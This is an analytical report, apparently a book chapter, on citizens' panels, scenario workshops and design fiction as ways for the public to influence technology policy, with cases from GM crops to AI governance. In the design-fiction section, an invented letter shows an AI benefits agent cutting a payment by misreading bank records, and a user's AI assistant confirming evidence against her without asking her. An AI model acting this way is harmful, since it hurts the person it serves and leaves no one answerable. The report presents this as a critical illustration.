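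Levidow reports that more than 20,000 people came to several hundred open meetings on GM crops, and that most of those who spoke were sceptical or hostile. An industry coalition replied that activists had hijacked the debate. The organisers had expected this problem and also ran private focus groups that excluded people active on the issue. Members read arguments for and against the crops with the names of the sources removed, so they could not consider whether a claim came from a seed company or a campaign group.

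The industry coalition was partly right, since people who give up an evening to discuss GM crops are not typical. But people who have thought about a subject for years are still members of the public, and organizers who admit only people without opinions will tend to conclude that the public has no opinion on the subject.

In March 2004 the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, announced that the government would accept the GM maize, with conditions, and oppose the GM beet and oilseed rape. This matched the field trials, which had found that wildlife did worse in the GM beet and rape than in ordinary crops, and better in the GM maize. Most people at the meetings had objected to GM crops in general, so if their opinion had been decisive, the government would have refused all three. The debate may have made ministers more careful about the conditions attached to the maize, but they evidently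 relied on the trials to decide which crops to accept.

The final decision was then made by a company, Bayer, which owned the maize. It withdrew the crop within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. Opponents got what they had asked for, a Britain without commercial GM crops, so a simple comparison of demands and outcomes would have counted "GM Nation?" as a success.

### The Austrian conference that parliament ignored

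In June 2003 a panel of Austrian citizens met in Vienna for a consensus conference on the use and abuse of genetic data. A council of eight people from industry and universities, which advised the government on research policy, commissioned it. Seifert (2006), in *Local steps in an international career*, interviewed organisers, journalists and experts, and found that the conference was one of 40 projects in a campaign to improve the image of science and technology. The public relations agency that ran the conference had never organised one before and wanted to learn how, in case a market for them developed.

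The organisers cared more about the technique than the subject. They considered nuclear energy, traffic and stem cells, and dropped all three as too controversial. Genetic data was a safe choice because nobody was arguing about it. The one relevant law about to change concerned reproductive medicine, but the organisers or the panel had set aside the debates that might have affected it, such as the one on stem cells.

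The panel asked for compulsory psychological counselling for patients who receive a grave diagnosis, strict data protection, caution about mass screening, and a lower minimum age for voluntary testing. A delegation handed the recommendations to the head of parliament, who promised to pass them on to members. Seifert found no mention of them in parliament's later deliberations. The press hardly covered the event, apart from the public broadcaster, which was involved in the campaign.

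An evaluation that the council helped to pay for, summarised in the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Participatory policy advice*, supports this account. The evaluators praised the balanced selection of the panel, the neutral moderation and how much the members had learned. They also found that nobody had settled what the conference was for, that the subject was vague and not very topical, and that the panel's statement was unremarkable. The deliberation went reasonably well, but it could hardly have changed a decision because no decision was pending.

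Austrians had changed their country's technology policy before, through protest and campaigning. In the late 1970s a mass movement stopped the government from switching on a finished nuclear power plant, and in the 1980s protesters blocked a hydropower project. In the 1990s the campaign against GM food led to some of Europe's strictest rules. Seifert attributes the GM rules to public pressure, not deliberation. Hundreds of round tables on GM crops in the same years produced no compromise.

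### When anyone listens

Hennen (2012), in *Why do we still need participatory technology assessment?*, summarises an earlier European comparison of 16 such procedures from the 1990s. The comparison examined whether politicians, organisations or journalists picked up the results, which Hennen calls resonance. This is close to what Jacquet and Van der Does call consideration.

Panels had the best chance of being heard when positions were still open and when the panels had a formal link to the body that would decide. They had little chance once a debate was well advanced, interest groups had settled their positions and a decision was close. They did better on subjects where officials were still looking for ideas, which in the late 1990s meant above all sustainable development. Procedures that universities ran on their own initiative got little response, while those of the Danish Board and the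 Rathenau Institute in the Netherlands, which had a defined role as advisers and worked in countries used to public involvement, got more.

The table applies these conditions to five decisions. One is a British consensus conference on GM plants, which the Science Museum in London organised in 1994 with money from a research council.

| Case | Were positions still open? | Link to whoever decided | Effect on a decision |
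|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 1987, gene technology | Partly; parliament had already restricted releases | Strong; parliament's advisory board ran it during the debate | Probable: animals left out of the research programme |
| UK, 1994, GM plants | Yes; there was little public debate | Weak; a museum ran it | None pending |
| Austria, 2003, genetic data | Yes | Weak; an agency ran it as part of an image campaign | None pending |
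| UK, 2003, GM crops | No | Government sponsored it with a vague promise | Little; the decision followed the field trials |
| UK, 2008, medical nanotechnology | Mostly | Strong; the council making the decision commissioned it | Probable, for one funding call |

The two probable successes had a strong link and at least some room for movement, as the comparison would predict. But they don't fit its warning about imminent decisions, because Parliament was already debating gene technology in 1987 and the research council needed its answer within months. Both cases support Levidow's recommendation that organisers hold public discussions while governments are deciding. The Austrian conference had ample openness but no decision to influence. An imminent decision probably does harm mainly when the people making it have already chosen sides.

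Five cases selected because somebody wrote about them can't establish a rule. Denmark's political system may also explain part of the apparent effect of a formal link. Dryzek and Tucker's *Deliberative innovation to different effect* compared conferences on GM food in Denmark, France and the United States, and found that the same format had very different potential in different political systems.

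### Hennen's defence

Hennen works at a German institute for technology assessment, so he is defending his own profession. He answers three criticisms of participation, the most common being that it has no impact. He agrees that its direct influence on decisions is usually minimal, but argues that independent scientific advice does no better. He says most of that advice becomes background knowledge for a few politicians and nobody can trace it from there, so it is unfair to hold citizens' panels to a higher standard than expert reports.

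It would be unfair to abolish citizens' panels for having little effect on decisions if expert reports have no more impact. But this doesn't show that the panels work, since both kinds of advice may be ineffective. Hennen proposes looking for resonance instead, which is sensible as long as nobody presents resonance as power over decisions. The British conference of 1994 is an example of such resonance. According to Levidow, industry and some ministries wanted looser rules on GM crops, and Environment Ministry officials found the panel's report useful in defending the existing rules.

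He also argues that critics have studied the wrong cases, often "free floating" exercises run by contractors without a public mandate. Austria's 2003 exercise was one of these. Anyone can check beforehand whether an organiser has a mandate, so the claim can be tested without counting every failure as free floating. The Danish survey is a partial test. The Board had as good a mandate as any organisation in the field, yet few members of parliament thought its conferences led to anything in parliament.

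Critics accuse governments of misusing consensus conferences to win acceptance for what they already plan. The method's spread gives some grounds for suspicion. By Seifert's count, about 22% of Denmark's consensus conferences dealt with biotechnology, compared with 58% of those in other countries. Foreign governments seem to have adopted the method largely for issues where they faced public resistance.

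Hennen accepts that organisers can steer a panel through the topic, the choice of participants and the moderation. He compares this to scientific fraud, which does not make the rules of science worthless. His best evidence against the view that these events simply produce consent is a study by Dryzek and colleagues of seven citizens' juries and conferences on GM food. In every case the citizens asked for more caution than the scientists and companies involved had wanted.

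This answers the charge that organisers write the panel's verdict, but a sponsor can also misuse the process before the panel meets or after it reports. In Austria, the organisers removed the contentious subjects in advance. *The Danish consensus conference model in Switzerland and France* compares two 1998 events, a Swiss forum on electricity and a French conference on GM food. It concludes that the democratic content of such events depends heavily on how organisers first frame the issue.

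After the British conference of 1994, the organisers announced that the panel had given GM plants its "qualified support". A campaign group published extracts from the panel's report to show how far it differed from government policy. In France, the parliamentary office that ran the 1998 conference turned the panel's conclusions into its own policy advice. The panel had wanted a citizens' commission inside the scientific committee that assessed GM crops, but the office recommended keeping the two separate. Jacquet and Van der Does saw no effect on policy-makers, but Levidow thinks the conference helped the government justify stricter rules that it was already moving towards, despite resistance from some of its own members.

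Levidow makes a deeper version of the complaint, which Hennen's examples don't address. Panels repeatedly asked who controls the technology, but the answers were safety measures, which a panel can support while accepting that somebody else has decided to develop the product. Members of the British panel discussed who was "in control" of biotechnology, but their report reduced this mostly to safety rules and patents. A Danish panel in 1999 wanted to keep GM products from falling under the control of monopolies, but the demand for accountability led to tighter assessment of physical risks.

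The remaining criticism is that experts' views displace the citizens' own. Hennen replies that no purely lay view exists, because layperson and expert are complementary roles, and an opinion on gene technology that owed nothing to experts would be uninformed. On this account, a panel resembles a jury. Its members have no stake in the matter, hear specialists who disagree, and judge what the evidence means for everyday life. If some members give up a belief during the process, they may do so because it was wrong.

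This is his strongest reply, and Danish practice supports it. Blok (2007), in *Experts on public trial*, studied a 2003 conference on putting a price on the environment. The citizens on the panel were not drowned out. They made economists defend the values built into their methods, which the economists did not do very well.

But jury trials don't let one side choose all the witnesses or decide what counts as evidence, and some of these organisers came close to doing so. In France, every expert who briefed the panel or testified to it was a scientist. In Britain in 1994, two members of the steering committee tried and failed to keep campaign groups they considered extreme off the list of experts, and the organisers allowed no minority report. At a Royal Society meeting in 2003, part of the scientific review that accompanied "GM Nation?", speakers could freely claim that the world needed GM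 crops, but the chair cut off people who disputed this, on the grounds that they were going beyond science. Hennen treats such things as poor project management, but they are also the main way a sponsor can get what it wants without telling anyone what to think.

### When a company makes the decision

The public and the president have already taken sides on how fast advanced AI should be developed, but the companies' recent reversal suggests that views are less settled than those on GM crops were in 2003. Views seem more open on other questions, such as which jobs should be kept for humans or what developers should have to disclose. A panel would probably find more willing listeners on these questions, although they are smaller than the question of pace.

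The formal link is harder to arrange. A citizens' panel can advise a parliament that is writing an AI law, much as the Danish ones did. But as Heierbacher points out, manufacturers and consumers make most decisions about technology, and parliaments make few. The company decides whether to train a larger model or release it. The Danish vote of 1987 and the British call of 2008 both changed the direction of publicly funded research, so citizens were advising the body that paid for it. At a private AI laboratory, the only outsiders who pay are investors and customers.

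Regulation is a less direct route, as in the case of the British maize. The government never refused the crop, but the company decided it was not worth growing under the conditions the government attached. A panel's demand for disclosure or testing could affect an AI developer in the same way, if an authority has the power to impose it.

A company may also listen to the public voluntarily. In the early 1990s a Danish panel deplored the idea of engineering animals to suit factory farming but endorsed genetic engineering to treat incurable diseases. Sclove reports that Novo Nordisk, a Danish biotechnology company, then re-evaluated its research strategy. He also quotes a European industrialist who found that public criticism helped product developers foresee objections and improve their products early.

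The story is plausible, because a company saves money if it finds out before developing a product that people will reject it. But the evidence is thin, since Sclove cites no internal decision and names no project that the company dropped. Novo Nordisk also had two reasons to care about Danish opinion that an AI laboratory may lack. Parliament had just shown that it would restrict gene technology, and the panel had left the company a profitable field that people approved of. An AI developer that is told to slow down may lose its lead to a rival if it complies. It would have more reason to listen if the panel objected to one use of its models and welcomed another.

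## Field reports from participatory scenario workshops

The Danish and British panels judged technologies that researchers could already describe in some detail. Many of the hardest questions about advanced AI concern systems that nobody has built yet, and experts disagree about what those systems will do. Scenario workshops suit this situation because participants can compare several futures without first agreeing on which is most likely.

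### How a group builds and uses scenarios

A group begins with a question and a date. The question should bear on a decision somebody has to make, such as "What should our government require of AI developers between now and 2036?" The group then lists driving forces, which are the trends and choices that could affect the answer. For AI these might include the price of chips, relations between the United States and China, the supply of electricity, and public trust. The group drops forces that would make little difference and puts the predictable ones into every scenario. The scenarios then differ in the forces that are both important and uncertain.

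Combining two such forces, each with two possible outcomes, gives four futures. One uncertainty about AI is whether a few companies or many organisations will control the strongest systems. Another is whether progress will be paced, with governments and developers holding it to agreed limits, or unrestrained. The table shows how one law would fare in each future. The law requires developers to let government inspectors test a new model for three months before release. The scenarios and the law are invented.

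| Scenario | The world in 2036 | What happens to the testing law |
|---|---|---|
| Few, paced | Three companies run the strongest systems and keep to limits agreed between governments. | It works, because inspectors know whom to visit and no company loses a race by waiting. After some years, most inspectors are former employees of the three companies. |
| Few, unrestrained | Three companies race. Each keeps its best system private, uses it to build the next one, and releases weaker versions. | Inspectors test the weaker versions and never see the most dangerous systems. |
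| Many, paced | Hundreds of firms, universities and public agencies run strong systems within shared limits. | Inspectors have a two-year backlog, and small developers give up. |
| Many, unrestrained | Anyone can download a strong system and alter it in a day. | Inspectors approve the original while thousands of altered copies circulate untested. |

The law works in only one of the four futures, but the group can improve it. Extending it to systems that companies use privately would help in the second future, and a free public testing centre for small developers would help in the third. Neither change would help much in the fourth, where the government would do better to spend its money protecting hospitals and power grids from misuse. The government might pass the amended law, start paying for protection as well, and watch how quickly freely available systems catch up with the companies'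 best. The exercise can't show how to divide the budget, because the scenarios have no probabilities.

The last step, called backcasting, starts from the future the group prefers and works back to the present. A group might prefer the third future, in which many organisations run strong systems within shared limits. For that to exist in 2036, the limits might have to be in force by 2033. Governments would need inspectors able to check compliance by 2030, so they would have to fund training in the next budget and start it next year.

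Crossing two uncertainties is quick and guarantees that the scenarios differ, but whoever picks the uncertainties also decides how the scenarios can differ. In all four futures in the table, for example, very strong AI systems exist by 2036. A participant who doubts this will happen, or who would rather nobody built such systems, has no scenario to argue from.

### Reacting, supplying and owning

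Participants can have three degrees of control over scenario work. With the least control, they react to scenarios written by experts, as readers of *AI 2027* do. With more control, they supply material such as trends, experiences or story ideas, and researchers help turn it into scenarios. With the most control, they run the process, write the scenarios and have authority over the outcome.

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, examined how often each happens. They searched the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, for papers published between January 2015 and January 2025. Of 555 records, they kept the 59 full papers that used scenarios to explore the future effects of an emerging technology. AI was the main subject of 21, all but one published in 2022 or later. They sorted the papers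 on a four-level scale of participation, which splits the lowest degree in two.

| Participants' role | Papers |
|---|---|
| None: the authors wrote and judged the scenarios themselves | 3 |
| Consult: participants ranked options or gave feedback | 21 |
| Include: participants could alter what the researchers had drafted | 13 |
| Collaborate: participants helped create the scenarios but had less authority than the researchers | 17 |
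| Own: participants had at least equal authority, including over the outcome | 5 |

Experts alone wrote the scenarios in 19 of the 21 papers in which people were only consulted. In all five papers at the highest level of participation, non-experts wrote them. In one of these, members of the ovaHimba, an indigenous people of Namibia and Angola, walked through their communities together and discussed what green energy technology they would want there.

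These figures describe academic computing, where researchers mostly use scenarios to improve a technology or find out what people think of it. Barnett and colleagues identified five main purposes, and none was to change a particular public decision. The most common purpose was to learn about people's needs and values, and it tended to go with the weakest form of participation. Even when a community owns a study, that ownership gives it no power over what a company or ministry then builds.

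Feeling ownership is also a separate matter, as a workshop in the Swedish city of Borås shows. *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, by Persson, Amann and colleagues, describes how ten managers of the municipal energy and environment company worked on the future of recycling. Two groups each chose a direction for seven sets of trends, such as whether energy would be plentiful or scarce. A facilitator entered their choices into ChatGPT, which drafted two scenarios while the managers listened to a presentation. The managers then discussed the drafts. In one of them, ChatGPT had presented a development as good news, but some managers considered it bad.

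Six of the ten participants answered a survey afterwards, and they tended to agree that creating a scenario had made them feel they owned it. But ChatGPT had written the first draft while they were not taking part, and Persson and colleagues acknowledge that it is as much of a black box as the expert it replaced. If people can feel they own a text they did not write, a questionnaire about ownership is weak evidence that they controlled what it said.

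### Plans that changed

Scenarios have fed most directly into policy documents in food and climate planning. In 2010 CCAFS, a research programme on climate change and food run by the agricultural research network CGIAR, began a scenarios project covering seven regions of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. Participants from different sectors built scenarios for their region, and modellers at two research institutes quantified them. CGIAR's *CCAFS scenario-guided policy and investment planning* describes how national policy teams then tested their draft policies in detail against versions of the scenarios adapted to each policy. The CCAFS handbook, *Crash testing policies*, is named after this step.

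An official from Ecuador's agriculture ministry found the worst-case scenarios most useful because they let the group examine the whole policy concretely, according to Our Common Future Under Climate Change, a 2015 scientific conference in Paris. The conference also reported that the latest draft of Tanzania's environment policy contained improvements based on scenarios. IFPRI, a food policy research institute that took part in the modelling, reported that Cambodia's climate plan for agriculture used scenarios to help set priorities and attached funding to those priorities. According to CCAFS's *Participatory building and analysis of multiple set of scenarios* (2020), Costa Rica's environment ministry used the method for its 2017 climate pledge and for the pledge's 2020 revision.

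This is better evidence than the Hawaiian climate law that followed the hotel-room scenarios, because here officials applied the scenarios to a policy they were still writing. However, the accounts come from the programme and its partners, which had reason to present the work as a success. "Informed by scenarios" could mean a rewritten budget or just an extra paragraph. Comparing drafts from before and after a workshop could show how much changed, and such drafts are much easier to find than a politician's private reasons.

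These workshops are weaker evidence about the public. CCAFS's *National climate, agriculture and socio-economic development policies and plans* describes designing the national exercises with governments, researchers and private companies. However, a ministry may find it easier to act on advice from people it already works with.

Denmark's scenario workshops gave residents a larger part. In 1992 the organisers invited residents, officials, business people and experts from four communities to discuss ecologically sustainable housing. *Scenario workshops and urban planning in Denmark* (Andersen and Jæger, 2001) explains that the organisers had written four scenarios of family life in 2010, one for each combination of answers to two questions: whether public authorities or the market would drive the change, and whether it would depend on new technology or new habits. In one, Mr Knud Hansen phones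 his kitchen on the way home and has the freezer pass a ready-made "eco-meal" to the microwave.

Participants criticised all four scenarios from their own experience, took whatever parts they liked, and built a vision of their own. The organisers did not ask them to pick a favourite or judge which scenario was most likely. People with the same role in different communities met first. Then everyone from the same community met and wrote a local plan for energy, water and waste.

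The project ended with a national plan for urban ecology, presented in January 1993, which the environment ministry partly implemented. Andersen and Jæger do not identify a measure that the ministry would otherwise have left out. Andersen also worked for the Danish Board of Technology, which promoted the method. All four scenarios met savings and pollution targets that Denmark had already adopted for 2010, so the workshops could have influenced how the country pursued those targets but not what they were. Participants said soon afterwards that they had learned a lot and that local dialogue had improved. Nobody monitored the four communities in the long run.

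### What people say they learned

The most famous scenario workshop took place in South Africa between Nelson Mandela's release in 1990 and the first elections open to all races in 1994. Twenty-two politicians, activists, academics and business people met three times at Mont Fleur, a conference centre outside Cape Town, to consider what the country might be like in 2002. They started with 30 stories instead of crossing two uncertainties. They kept the nine that were plausible and internally consistent, rejecting one in which the Chinese Red Army helped to liberate the country, and then reduced the nine to four.

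Global Business Network's *The Mont Fleur Scenarios* (1996) reprints four scenarios that a national newspaper first carried as an insert in 1992. In "Ostrich", the white government avoids a negotiated settlement. In "Lame Duck", a settlement produces a new government that is too weak to act. In "Icarus", a popular new government spends more than the country can afford. "Flight of the Flamingos" combines sustainable policies, inclusive growth, and democracy. The team presented the scenarios to more than fifty groups.

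The scenarios' names caught on. A preacher urged a congregation to be flamingos, a caller to a rural radio station worried about a lame duck, and President F. W. de Klerk was quoted as saying "I am not an Ostrich". This is good evidence of consideration, meaning that leaders and the public took up the scenarios. The larger claim is that "Icarus" helped turn the African National Congress (ANC), Mandela's party, towards the cautious budgets that surprised many people after 1994.

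Two members of the team, Trevor Manuel and Tito Mboweni, later ran the finance ministry and the central bank. Vincent Maphai, one of the workshop's conveners, said both were "aimed at one thing: preventing the Icarus scenario", according to Reos Partners, a consultancy co-founded by the workshop's facilitator, Adam Kahane. Mboweni told bankers "We are not Icarus" at his inauguration banquet in 1999.

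Mboweni's line is weak evidence under Pfeffer's test for influence, because a new central bank governor would want to reassure bankers whether or not a workshop had changed his mind. Maphai's testimony is stronger evidence because he observed the cabinet closely, but he had also helped to organise the workshop. The ANC was hearing the same warning from many other sources. *Scenarios of change in South Africa* (Galer, 2004) describes two earlier scenario projects sponsored by large companies. The project teams spoke to at least 70,000 people in total, and one of the projects also warned of a weak populist government.

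Critics of Mont Fleur mostly accept that it was influential but object to what it was used for. Africa Is Country's *The future of white South Africa* (2014) describes it as the best-known of several attempts to win ANC policy-makers over to orthodox economics over wine. The economist Sampie Terreblanche, whom Galer quotes, regarded the scenario projects of those years as an effort by big business to keep its privileges under democracy. His description fits the company-sponsored projects better than Mont Fleur, which came from the University of the Western Cape and included some of the left's most influential economists. But if the critics are right about Mont Fleur's effect, a process can be open to opposing views and still lead to a policy that most of the public had no chance to discuss.

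Admirers and critics therefore agree that the workshops had an influence, but neither side has shown it. Galer, a former scenario planner in industry, left the question open in 2004 and planned interviews to settle it. A record of what Manuel and Mboweni thought about public spending before the first workshop, in September 1991, would help more than anything they said later.

Mont Fleur and the company projects that preceded it may also have encouraged the South African government to make a habit of producing its own scenarios. It did so first in 2003 and again in Policy Co-ordination and Advisory Services' *South Africa Scenarios 2025* (2008).

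The people in the EUARENAS project had much less power. *Democratising Futures, Reinvigorating Democracy* (Trowbridge, 2024) describes three European municipalities that tried participatory foresight between November 2021 and May 2023. Residents interviewed each other about their experiences of local democracy, then used those stories to work out how it might change. In later workshops, groups of residents and others used building blocks, collages and photographs to depict the democracy they would like, and listed what would have to happen first.

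The researchers had asked the municipalities to invite people who are usually left out of local decisions. Two municipalities found this hard. In one, recruitment took a long time while staff were dealing with people fleeing the war in Ukraine. In the other, municipal teams showed little interest in involving young people.

In questionnaires, staff who had run the workshops said that all three municipalities had used the results, for example to set neighbourhood priorities, inform development strategies or run a team-building exercise. Trowbridge does not identify a decision that would have been different without the workshops. The staff also described obstacles to using the results. One said that many of the ideas needed political initiative and that drastic changes were risky with elections coming. Another said that colleagues did not know how to use the findings.

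Officials also trusted statistics and opinion polls more, considering them quicker and less biased. Their preference was partly justified, since a collage made by a dozen people can't show how many residents agree with it. But polls can only cover options that somebody has already thought of, so the two methods would work better together.

Learning is still a result. A resident who now sees how a council budget affects the next decade has gained something even if the budget stays the same. But people tend to speak well of an exercise they have just spent a day on, so controlled experiments are a better test of whether scenarios change how people think.

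### Workshops on AI

*Anticipating Risks and Identifying Governance Measures for the Use of genAI*, by Ullstein, Hohendanner and Grossklags, describes the largest of the recent AI exercises, the Global AI Dialogues. The dialogues involved 284 people in Germany, Nigeria, Japan, India, Mexico and Bolivia between July and December 2024. Each lasted up to six hours and covered either generative AI, which produces text and images, or technology that analyses faces.

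Participants received reading material in advance and tried out the technology at the workshop. In small groups, they picked a question such as "What if generative AI systems were established in public services?" and mapped the consequences. They voted on which consequences mattered most. Finally, they described a desirable future and worked back to the measures it would require.

Depending on the country, 96% to 100% of participants said generative AI could be part of a desirable future if it met certain conditions, and 75% to 100% said the same of face analysis. More than nine in ten wanted legally binding rules for both. Participants in the face-analysis groups rated an international AI safety institute among the bodies they would trust most to make AI safe. Participants in Nigeria and Bolivia looked to the companies that develop AI, whereas the American public has little trust in those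 companies.

Self-selection probably partly explains the near-unanimous support for generative AI, because someone who thinks AI has no place in a good future may not give up a day to discuss it. The organisers paid participants and chose each group from the registrants to mix ages, genders and levels of knowledge about AI, but like the assemblies' quotas, this can't correct for who came forward.

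The format may also have helped. The question about public services starts with the technology already in place, and the groups went on to plan measures only if they thought it could belong in a desirable future. A group that wanted to keep AI out of the benefits office had less to do in the afternoon. But the organisers also handed out cards describing risks from the academic literature, which presumably pushed opinion the other way. The two influences may have cancelled out. Running some groups without the cards would have helped to show the cards' effect.

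In *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) report on a smaller workshop with a more specialised group. Participants discussed whether and how developers should publish the parts of an AI system, such as its code, training data or "weights" (the numbers that store what it has learned), so that others can run and change it. This question bears directly on whether a few organisations or many will control strong systems. Of the 75 people who registered, 41 were from universities, 15 from non-profits, 11 from industry, seven from government and one from a foundation. Most lived in the United States.

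The organisers asked participants to imagine the world they wanted in ten years and then plan the steps towards it. The groups wanted shared prosperity, democratic control of AI and protection of the environment, but disagreed on specific measures. One group listed "Openness is not voluntary; it is compulsory" alongside an exception for systems that should stay closed to protect marginalised communities. Some participants wanted legal protection for people who publish models, while others wanted developers to be liable for foreseeable harm.

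The organisers decided not to seek a consensus because they thought it could silence minorities. Their record is more honest than a list of agreed principles would have been, and a legislator could use it to identify the real conflicts. But the legislator would still have to choose between protection and liability, and could cite the workshop in support of either.

The organisers started from their own invitation list and asked the people on it to suggest others, so those who registered were likely to care about openness already and were not a cross-section of the public. Several participants helped write the paper, and a researcher who helped lead the workshop also led the analysis of what people had said. Smith and colleagues acknowledge possible selection bias. A workshop like this widens the discussion beyond the companies, but mainly to other professionals.

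Both AI exercises also left out a step that makes scenarios useful, which is testing the same measure in several contrasting futures. Participants instead described consequences or a future they wanted. A rule that developers must publish their models might spread power in a world of cautious progress, but it could be a disaster in a world where anyone can turn a published model into a weapon. Participants who imagine only the world they hope for have less reason to notice that risk.

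### Who has to answer

Neither AI exercise led to a reported decision, and nobody was obliged to reply to either. Ullstein and colleagues had earlier asked 61 policy-makers and advisers what they would like to learn from the public. This was a sensible start, but it did not commit the respondents to using what the public said.

Andersen and Jæger concluded from the Danish workshops that the method works best when there is a "customer" who needs the results and wants to use them. The managers in Borås were their own customers, and the facilitators based the company's plans on the discussion. In the food and climate workshops, the customer was a ministry working on a draft. Expert scenarios can routinely have customers. PBL Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency's *Using scenarios for environmental, nature and spatial planning policy* (2019) reports that Dutch scenario studies already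 feed into national policy on water and nature.

After Mont Fleur, Kahane argued nearly the opposite, that scenario work must stay separate from formal negotiations because people speak freely only when they are telling stories and not making commitments. For example, an ANC member proposed a scenario called "Growth through Repression", a play on the party's slogan "Growth through Redistribution", and so started a discussion the left could hardly have had in a party meeting.

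Both views fit the evidence, because the participants differed. Mont Fleur needed no customer because some of its members were about to govern the country and could apply what they had learned. A workshop for the heads of AI laboratories could be equally informal and still influence decisions. Residents, nurses and students do not make decisions about AI, so their scenarios will matter only if someone who does has agreed beforehand to respond to them.

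## Field reports from design fiction

In a scenario workshop, people have to picture a whole society ten years ahead, which is hard for anyone who has never tried it. Design fiction starts from a single item from that society, such as a user manual or a job advertisement, and people work out the rest for themselves.

### From designers' objects to the public's

Julian Bleecker, a designer and engineer, set out the idea of design fiction in a 2009 essay. He placed it between having an idea and building it, and wanted makers to be free of the demands of the mass market. Anthony Dunne and Fiona Raby developed the wider field of speculative design in their 2013 book *Speculative Everything*. They picture futures as widening cones. The narrowest contains what will probably happen if present trends continue, and most commercial design stays inside it. The widest contains everything the laws of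 physics allow. The futures people would prefer lie somewhere in the middle, and designers look for them by making imaginary things and discussing them with the public.

In *Using Design Fiction to Negotiate Political Questions*, Darby, Whicher and colleagues trace this history and add the film scholar David Kirby's idea that showing an imaginary technology at work in a film can persuade a large audience that it is necessary, feasible and benign. Speculative designers usually want people to question a technology instead. *Speculating for Epiplexity* (2026) describes their aim as provoking reflection rather than making a product easier to use or sell.

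At first, professionals made the objects and everybody else reacted to them. *AI as a Citizen* (Osipova, Tost and colleagues, 2024) describes how the method gradually moved into workshops where people with no design training invent the objects or write the stories themselves.

### A benefits letter from 2031

An organiser first picks an assumption about the future and turns it into an everyday object. People then handle or read it, and the organiser records what they accept and what they refuse. Finally, the organiser translates those reactions into questions that a government could answer.

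Suppose that by 2031 an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, runs a housing benefits office. The everyday thing could be a letter. (The letter and the reactions to it are invented.)

> Dear Ms Rees,
>
> From 1 March I am reducing your housing payment from £610 to £440 a month. Your bank records show that another adult has paid you £170 a month since October. Your personal assistant confirmed this on 9 February at 03:14.
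>
> If you disagree, reply to this message. A second agent will review my decision within four minutes. This office has no staff.
>
> Housing Support Agent 7

The organisers could enclose Ms Rees's bank statement, on which each payment is marked "van loan, thanks". Her brother is paying back money he owes her. Her AI assistant, which deals with officials for her, truthfully confirmed the payments but never asked her what they were for.

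The letter gives people more to react to than a survey would. A survey would probably ask whether people should be able to appeal to a human, and most respondents would say yes.

| Detail | Possible reactions | Question for the government |
|---|---|---|
| A second agent reviews the decision in four minutes | Some readers refuse any review by a machine. Others prefer it to waiting three months for an official. | Should claimants be able to choose, and should the old payment continue while they wait? |
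| The assistant confirmed the payments at 03:14 | "I never told them that." | Can someone's AI agent give evidence against her without asking her? |
| The agent read her bank records | Some readers mind this more than the cut. | Must an agent ask what a payment is for before acting on it? |
| The office has no staff | "Who gets into trouble if both of them are wrong?" | Which official answers for the decision and can reverse it? |

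Few people would list their own assistant testifying against them among their worries about AI until they saw it happen to Ms Rees, although a well-designed survey could cover all of this.

Like the emergency call that participants acted out in Snohomish, the letter shows only a machine's failure. The organisers could balance it by giving half the readers a different letter, in which the same agent uses the same bank records to find that Ms Rees is owed another £170 a month. If those readers don't mind the empty office, the first group may have been objecting to the mistake more than to the missing human.

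### What governments did with it

ProtoPolicy, a British pilot project, used the method to explore ageing in the summer of 2015. At a workshop in Halton, Lancashire, 14 people, some of them from an exercise class for the over-70s, discussed ideas from the Conservative manifesto and invented "what if" stories set five, ten or more years ahead. People at a sheltered housing scheme in Cornwall built on their work. A studio called Design Friction then developed several concepts, and the project's managers chose two. One was a job description for a "Smart Object Therapist", who makes sure that household devices suit their owners. The other was Soulaje, a wearable device that people could use to end their own lives, presented with a user guide and a short film.

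Darby and colleagues presented both at the House of Commons in July and interviewed an MP and three civil servants. The MP had passed Soulaje to a researcher, reported that it "hit a nerve", and thought design fiction looked further ahead than political decisions usually do. The civil servants, who had all used design fiction before, were more worried about treating a few people's reactions as evidence. A euthanasia device could also easily start an argument about legalising euthanasia, when the research was about growing old at home.

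Darby and colleagues do not name any decision that the project changed, and they do not connect Soulaje to Parliament's vote that September, when it rejected the assisted dying bill by 330 votes to 118.

Superflux, a London design studio, had a much more powerful audience. The energy ministry and the prime minister's office of the United Arab Emirates commissioned it to help leaders think about energy policy up to 2050. It built a model city that showed five futures and displayed the costs and carbon emissions of each. In Superflux's *Why We Need to Imagine Different Futures*, the transcript of a 2017 talk, co-founder Anab Jain recalls a participant who said he could never tell his son to stop driving. She led the group to a device that gave off the polluted air they could expect if nothing changed, and she says smelling it once was enough to make the point.

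The claim that the work influenced the country's energy strategy for 2050 comes from the designers themselves. Jain says the government announced billions for renewables the next day, but adds, "We don't know what part our future experiences played in this decision". In *The Future Energy Lab* (2017), Superflux makes a stronger claim, crediting the work with "immediate, actionable insights" towards the strategy and its $163 billion of investment.

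The timing counts against the stronger claim. According to Singapore International Energy Week's *UAE turns green with new power plan to 2050* (2017), the plan set out an energy mix of 44% renewables, 38% gas, 12% "clean fossil" and 6% nuclear, and projected savings of more than 700 billion dirhams. Officials don't work out figures like these overnight, so they had very probably settled the plan before anyone smelled the air. Superflux had also built its city from the ministry's own projections. The event may have made energy executives readier to carry out the plan, and interviews with them could test that. But the audience consisted of leaders, officials and company heads, so even a proven effect would show only that design fiction can move people who already have power. A few months later, the studio was still looking for ways to translate such experiences into policy, as it wrote in Superflux's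 *Can Speculative Evidence Inform Decision Making?*

France's armed forces ministry hired science-fiction writers and illustrators to imagine its future enemies. It looked far ahead because a nuclear missile submarine takes more than 20 years to develop and then patrols for about 30, so one that engineers began planning in 2022 will have to cope with the conflicts of the 2070s. Roussié, Denis-Rémis and Colas (2022), who all worked for the organisations running the programme, explain in *La Red Team Défense* that the writers had no military experience and were free to invent threats that France might face between 2030 and 2060. Scientists and officers briefed them so that the stories would be plausible. In a film made for one story, a soldier back from a mission describes seeing corpses and holiday advertisements in the same field of view on the battlefield.

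This programme, the Red Team, is credited with a specific decision. Defense News' *French military turns to sci-fi to fight Russia hacking, spur innovation* (2022) reports that in November 2021 the writers came up with Myriade, a programme to detect the manipulation of public opinion. The following March, a fake video appeared in which Ukraine's president seemed to tell his soldiers to surrender, and French military leaders brought Myriade forward. The source is Emmanuel Chiva, then head of the defence innovation agency, who gave no details because Myriade is classified.

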